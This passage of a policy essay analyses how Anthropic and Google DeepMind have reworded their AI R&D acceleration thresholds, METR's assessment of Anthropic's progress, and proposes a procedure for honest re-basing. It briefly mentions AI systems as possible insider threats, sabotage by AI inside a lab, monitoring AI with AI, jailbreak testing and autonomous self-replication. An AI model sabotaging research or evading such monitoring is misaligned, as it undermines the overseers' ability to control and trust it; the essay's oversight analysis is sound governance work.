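Forecasting is also harder because Anthropic is buying a great deal of computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the filing of 2 November put Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion. More compute may improve future models even if AI's help stays the same, and that part of the improvement does not count towards the threshold. METR could exclude compute as the cause of past acceleration because Anthropic has records of the compute it used. For models it has not trained yet, Anthropic must estimate both how much faster progress will be and how much of the speedup will come from the new chips.

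### What followed from the determination

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. According to Zinner, version 3.4 of the policy sets out plans for this level, including one that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic would record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

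This plan addresses a risk that Anthropic described in the prospectus. As AI does more of the company's work, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, and these may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. But comprehensive records help only if somebody can understand them, and Anthropic plans to use AI for much of that work. The AI that interprets the records would then need to be tested at least as carefully as the systems it monitors.

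Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models pursue the goals it intends. These would include interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Its Risk Reports are to describe its progress. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

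The most definite requirement, external review of heavily redacted risk reports, applies only to reports covering a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's determination concerned future models and the company's overall pace, and Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 as below the threshold. On a literal reading, the company could have met its threshold without having any model to which the requirement applied.

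Anthropic may well intend to apply it anyway, and METR had just shown that an outside review was possible. But a threshold that measures a company's pace should have consequences for the whole company. For example, a framework could require external review of every risk report published after the determination, regardless of which models the report covered.

### Reactions

Most of the published reactions came before the determination and responded to METR's findings. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the redacted report, thought the threshold had already been crossed and called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra worried more that progress would compound. If better models speed up research, which produces still better models, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

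Cotra presents this as an extrapolation rather than a settled forecast, and much depends on how far the observed speed-up reflects a lasting feedback loop. A year of data with a ratio between 1.1 and 2.9 is a weak basis for predicting how the ratio will change. Diminishing returns also count against the extrapolation, as Cotra's estimate of the growing demand for research labour shows. But METR did not find an obvious bottleneck, so a developer should not count on one to slow progress.

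Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make METR's result somewhat more credible, because the investigators were not trying to confirm what they already believed. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for granting the access but supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could give lawmakers the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors, so it would address Anthropic's stated reason for secrecy better than full publication would.

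Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, Anthropic will meet the part of its threshold about replacing its staff roughly a year after it met the part about pace. That would support METR's warning in May that research could accelerate dramatically before AI automated all of it.

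After the determination, Zinner criticised the lack of public evidence rather than the conclusion. Brinsa, writing on the day of the filing, was more concerned about delay. If a model helps to build its successor, the months before the company discloses an internal advance may be the only time when outsiders could have influenced what came next. The private August estimate, for example, became public almost three months later.

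### The same progress against four references

The public figures support very different conclusions depending on the reference.

| Reference | Result from public figures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of 2018 to 2024 | Roughly 2.7 to 3.6, by joining two estimates | One consistent measure for the whole period |
| Pace of March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Most of the supporting evidence |
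| No-AI pace | About 1.6 to 1.7, if AI's share is 80 per cent | The reasons for that share |
| Previous model | About 4.7 index points, the same as the step before | Any measure of speed |

Before adopting the current test, Anthropic used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Nobody has published a direct comparison with that period, but a rough one is possible. Growth in Epoch AI's public index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, close to the start of METR's window. If the same was true of Anthropic's models, their present pace is about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). With METR's lower ratio for all developers, the figure is about 2.7 times (1.4 × 1.9).

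Joining estimates from two indexes is risky, and the old wording covered years long before the break. Still, even METR's lowest ratio of 1.1 gives a total of about 2.1. Judged on pace alone, Anthropic would very likely have crossed a threshold based on those years. It would have been most of the way to that threshold in 2024, when developers were adopting a new training method and AI was doing little of the research.

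METR's own window has the best public support, because METR measured progress before and after October 2025 on the same index. It is also a fair stand-in for one of the two references in Anthropic's test, the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI, though AI was already helping somewhat by 2025. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the interval extends far to either side, so this comparison can support "plausibly crossed" but not a firm answer.

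The comparison with the no-AI pace is harder to satisfy. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, METR's central estimates imply that progress is only 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and its whole range of 1.3 to 3 implies 1.2 to 2.1 times. If progress is exactly twice as fast as it used to be, AI would have to account for the entire acceleration to meet this part of the test, unless progress without AI has slowed.

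Anthropic's private August estimate, just under 2, was higher than these figures even though it was made earlier. The most likely reason is that the company used leading indicators, while METR's ratio covers only models that already exist. The estimates also differ in how they separate AI's contribution from other factors, so the gap is not evidence that this contribution shrank in the autumn.

This part of the test makes the determination a stronger claim than it first appears. To meet both conditions, Anthropic must expect progress at about 2.7 times the old pace if AI's share stays at 80 per cent, or 2.25 times if the share rises to 90 per cent. Both figures are well above METR's central estimate for October, so Anthropic must either expect a considerable further acceleration, a larger role for AI or a fall in the no-AI pace, or be reading its own test more loosely, as Cotra did. The filing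 gives no figure that would show which of these is true.

Comparing each model with the previous one would have shown only two equal steps between the Fable models, which gave no reason to suspect that Anthropic was about to announce that it had met its threshold.

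## Changing the baseline without concealing a change in the threshold

A fixed baseline prevents drift only until the developer rewrites the document that contains it. Anthropic used five wordings for its AI R&D threshold between October 2024 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind used three between May 2024 and September 2025. Many of these changes had good reasons, but when a developer reports that it is below its threshold, readers need to know whether it would also have been below the previous year's threshold.

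### Anthropic's five wordings

| Date | Change | Reason Anthropic gave | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold with two tests: replacing an entry-level researcher, or dramatic acceleration | Rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate risks | New threshold |
| March 2025 | Split the two tests into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | To clarify which thresholds need more than its current safeguards | Same tests, different safeguards |
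| February 2026 | Dropped the entry-level test and kept 2018 to 2024 as the baseline | The changelog refers readers to a separate announcement | Harder to meet |
| April 2026 | Replaced 2018 to 2024 with the no-AI pace, required a plausible link to automation, and added a test of replacing all research staff | Readers had found the wording ambiguous | Depends on the facts |
| July 2026 | Added a comparison with the fastest extended pace of the past | A steady pace should not count as acceleration | Harder to meet |

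The March 2025 split changed only the consequences of meeting each test. In October 2024, Anthropic expected that meeting either test would require protection against state-level attackers, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) made that protection compulsory for acceleration but no longer mentioned it for the entry-level test. Two months later, the company amended a footnote so that the security standard for AI R&D-4 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at that level was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not theft. The reason is sensible, but the amendment shows that a developer can reduce the requirements attached to a threshold without changing the threshold.

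Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job without doubling the pace of progress no longer met any AI R&D threshold. GovAI points out that Anthropic also stopped promising the "affirmative case" about misaligned models that AI R&D-4 had required, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. Version 3.0 also dropped the thousandfold figure, so the threshold still had a baseline period but no longer a number for it.

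Anthropic presented the April change as a clarification on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's changelog. It did not mention in either place that the no-AI pace had replaced the pace of 2018 to 2024, which was the most important change. Readers had to find that by comparing the texts or reading the redline, a copy with the edits marked.

The July entry is much better because Anthropic describes the exact case it wanted to exclude, explains why, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

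### The same facts under each wording

The structure of a revision sometimes shows whether it made the threshold harder or easier to meet. If the developer only adds a condition, the threshold can only become harder to meet. The July change did this, so any facts that meet the July wording also meet the April wording. If the developer only adds another way to meet the threshold, it can only become easier. Replacing the baseline can have either effect, so someone has to apply both wordings to the same facts to find out which.

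In the table below, a pace of 1 is the average for 2018 to 2024. The first column covers both the October 2024 and March 2025 wordings.

| Facts | 2024 and 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model can replace an entry-level researcher, and the pace stays at 1 | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| New chips raise the pace to 2, and AI contributes nothing | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
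| The pace stays at 1, but would be 0.5 without AI | Not met | Not met | Probably met | Not met |
| The pace is 2, and would be 1.2 without AI | Met | Arguable | Not met | Not met |

All the wordings agree when AI alone doubles an otherwise unchanged pace. They disagree in less simple cases, which include most real ones. The earlier numerical test applied regardless of the cause, but in February Anthropic began to ask whether "a model could compress" two years of progress into one, which changed the result for the chips. The last row is arguable under the February wording because the model contributed to the doubling but did not cause all of it.

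### Eighty-one-fold and a thousandfold

The numbers in Anthropic's policies are easy to misread as a large change in the threshold. Since April 2026, the policy has illustrated a doubling in the rate of progress with a baseline of 9-fold a year, so twice the rate is 81-fold a year. The older threshold was about 1,000-fold a year, based on an estimated rate of 35-fold. Progress of 81-fold in a year would meet the new threshold as illustrated, but it is only about a twelfth of what the older one required.

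Growth compounds, so it is better to compare the two in years of progress. An 81-fold increase takes about 1.24 years at the old pace of 35-fold a year (ln 81 ÷ ln 35) and two years at the new pace of 9-fold a year. A laboratory that achieved it in one year would therefore have an acceleration ratio of 1.24 against the old baseline and 2 against the new one. To achieve a thousandfold increase in one year, a laboratory that normally progressed 9-fold a year would have to go more than three times as fast as usual.

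However, Anthropic offers the 9 as an illustration, not a measurement. The 9 also excludes the improvements after training that the 35 included. Without them, the old figure would have been 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12-fold a year, and doubling that pace would have meant about 138-fold a year. Against that baseline, an 81-fold year gives a ratio of about 1.8. Most of the apparent gap between the two policies therefore comes from the difference in which improvements the two figures include.

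Whether the new wording raises or lowers the threshold also depends on the rate assumed for progress without AI. If that rate were 50-fold a year, the new wording would require 2,500-fold progress in a year, so a year of thousandfold progress would meet only the old threshold.

This second case seems closer to what happened. Rough public estimates for autumn 2026 put Anthropic's progress at 2.7 to 3.6 times its pace before April 2024, but only 1.6 to 1.7 times the pace it would have had without AI. The ratio is therefore well above 2 against the old baseline but below 2 against the new one. These estimates do not measure effective compute, so they cannot prove that Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold. But they suggest that the April change made the threshold considerably harder to meet, because progress had sped up since 2024 for reasons other than help from AI.

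### From 3X to 2X to "substantially" at Google

Google's acceleration level began with a number, changed it, and then lost it.

| Version | Multiple | Baseline | What the model must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "e.g." 3X, for algorithmic progress | No dates | It could accelerate research if deployed widely |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "e.g. 2x", for AI progress | 2020 to 2024 | It can accelerate AI development, or already has |
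| 3.0, September 2025 | None | "Historical rates" | It has already accelerated AI development |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None | "Historical rates" | It has already accelerated AI development |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) applied its 3X figure to algorithmic progress alone, while Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) applied its 2X figure to total progress. If algorithms improve three times as fast and training compute grows as before, total progress is exactly twice as fast in Anthropic's illustration and about 2.3 times as fast with Redwood Research's weights. Version 2.0 therefore kept the threshold at roughly the same level, although the lower figure makes it look easier to meet. It also added a dated baseline, which was a clear improvement.

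Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) undid that improvement. Suppose AI had helped raise the pace to 2.1 times that of 2020 to 2024. Under the February 2025 wording, Google would have struggled to argue that it was below the level, even though "e.g." made 2x an example rather than a strict rule. Under the September wording, whether it had reached the level would depend on what Google means by "substantially" and "historical".

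The change from "can or has been used" to "has been used" is less noticeable but may matter more. Under the February 2025 wording, a model that could double the pace of Google's research met the level even if Google had not yet used it. Since September 2025, such a model meets the level only after Google has used it and progress has sped up, so the threshold no longer gives advance warning.

Google's stated reason does not explain either change. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, write that Google "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. Other levels may have been sharpened, but a definition without dates or a multiple is less precise than one with both. There could be good reasons for the changes, for example that the pace of 2020 to 2024 no longer seemed a fair picture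 of normal progress by late 2025, but Google hasn't given one.

Some of Google's revisions made a threshold easier to meet. Its level for full automation originally required AI to do the work "at a fraction of human labor costs", then at a competitive cost, and finally at roughly comparable cost. A system that cost as much as the researchers it replaced would have failed the first wording but would pass the latest one.

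### Moving the alert threshold

Google can change its alert thresholds, which serve as early warnings, without publishing a new version of its framework. Since 2025, it has allowed itself to adjust them, presumably downward, if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small. Under the 2025 versions, if a model triggered an alert but was still far from the critical level, Google might respond by adding more tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) instead lists updating the alert threshold as a possible response.

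Suppose Google thinks a score of 90 per cent on a research test corresponds to the critical level, and sets the alert at 70 per cent. A model scores 72 per cent, but experts find that it is nowhere near able to speed up real research. Raising the alert to 80 per cent would prevent another false alarm, but if the experts are wrong, it would remove a correct warning. If they are right, the test is easier than Google thought, and 90 per cent is probably a poor estimate of the critical level too. Google should replace the test or work out again what its scores mean before choosing a new alert level.

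For AI R&D, outsiders would have trouble noticing any of this. Google may base the alert on information about its own research progress instead of test scores, and its disclosure rules do not mention changes to alert thresholds. A short public log listing the date, direction and reason for each change would help, even if Google kept the scores secret. One increase after a false alarm is unremarkable, but four in a year would suggest that Google was raising the threshold as its models improved.

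### When a revision is justified

Anthropic's February wording was ambiguous. Some readers apply the threshold to researcher productivity and others to AI progress, so they can reach opposite conclusions about whether it has been met. Leaving the threshold as it was would have been worse than changing it.

A threshold can also miss the danger it was meant to capture. Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, the company concluded that the level of this ability it had originally considered did not call for stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. Had it kept the old threshold, Anthropic would have spent effort on safeguards it no longer thought necessary. GovAI supports revising frameworks in general, arguing that they need to change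 as capabilities and risks grow and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

Anthropic also never promised to keep its policy unchanged. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February rewrite, stresses that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was.

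### The suspicion that the line moves with the developer

Critics worry that a developer will find faults in its threshold just as it is about to cross it, and the timing of Anthropic's changes gives this worry some support. Anthropic dropped the entry-level test two weeks after announcing that it was becoming hard to rule out. The July revision took effect one week before the date by which METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold.

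An older example concerns the rules for testing. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to demonstrate the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in its policy. The new policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the buffer. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and it deserves credit for reporting the lapses itself. But someone outside the company could reasonably ask why it changed the rules to fit its practice instead of meeting the original ones.

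The timing has an innocent explanation too. People rarely argue about the exact meaning of a threshold that is years away, so ambiguities tend to be noticed when a developer gets close. The July revision probably made no difference to Anthropic's own result, because it excluded companies whose pace was steady, and Anthropic's was rising. In its share-sale filing of 10 November, the company announced that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on a doubling it had already observed. It would be very unlikely to rely on a forecast for this if it had revised the policy to avoid meeting the threshold.

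According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Lighter consequences may therefore make a developer more honest about crossing a threshold, but they also make crossing it matter less. GovAI notes that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the February rewrite.

On balance, the evidence does not show that Anthropic moved its threshold in bad faith, but readers should be able to tell which way the threshold moved without guessing at motives. The two revisions with a clear direction, in February and July 2026, both made the threshold harder to meet, and the public figures suggest that the April revision did too.

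### A procedure for honest re-basing

Re-basing a threshold means replacing its baseline. It is honest if a reader can see how the change affected the result.

The developer should start by publishing the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic has published redlines with several of its updates, including April 2026's, but not with version 2.1, which split the threshold, or version 3.0, which dropped half of it. A redline of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, so the developer should instead print the two definitions in adjacent columns, with what each requires when a model crosses the threshold.

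The developer should then report results under both wordings for an overlapping period. Two full assessments would be a reasonable minimum, because a single result might reflect an unusual model. At Anthropic's rate of reporting, two assessments would take six months to a year. The developer can do this without revealing secret data, for example by reporting that its pace was 2.3 times the old reference and 1.5 times the new one.

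The old wording should also remain binding until the first of those assessments is complete. Otherwise, a developer that expects a bad result could change the threshold just before the result arrives. If the developer believes the old wording would require pointless safeguards, it can ask its board for an exception, but it should publish the result that led to the request.

Next, the developer should state the direction of the change plainly. With the figures above, it would say that the company is over its old threshold and under its new one. It should also describe one realistic case that would meet the old wording but not the new, and one that would meet the new but not the old, or state that no such case exists. For the July revision, a laboratory in which AI makes up for a slowdown would meet only the old wording, and no case would meet only the new.

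Comparing each wording only with the previous one would let drift return. Three revisions that each raise the required pace by 25 per cent nearly double it (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), yet the developer could truthfully call each one modest. Every revision should therefore also include a comparison with the original threshold. If it becomes impossible to measure the original, the developer should explain why and give the last reliable result.

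Finally, someone outside the company should check the work. Neither Anthropic's process nor Google's currently requires an outsider to test the new wording on the old facts. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic promises to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may have no time to object. Google's internal governance bodies review each update.

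Anthropic already has most of what it would need for an outside check on a change of baseline. It commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Either review could cover the change. The reviewer would need to see the unpublished estimates under both wordings, and should ask what the company knew about its results when it drafted the change. A 30-day notice period would give others time to find ambiguities before the new wording took effect, which might have spared Anthropic at least one of its revisions in 2026.
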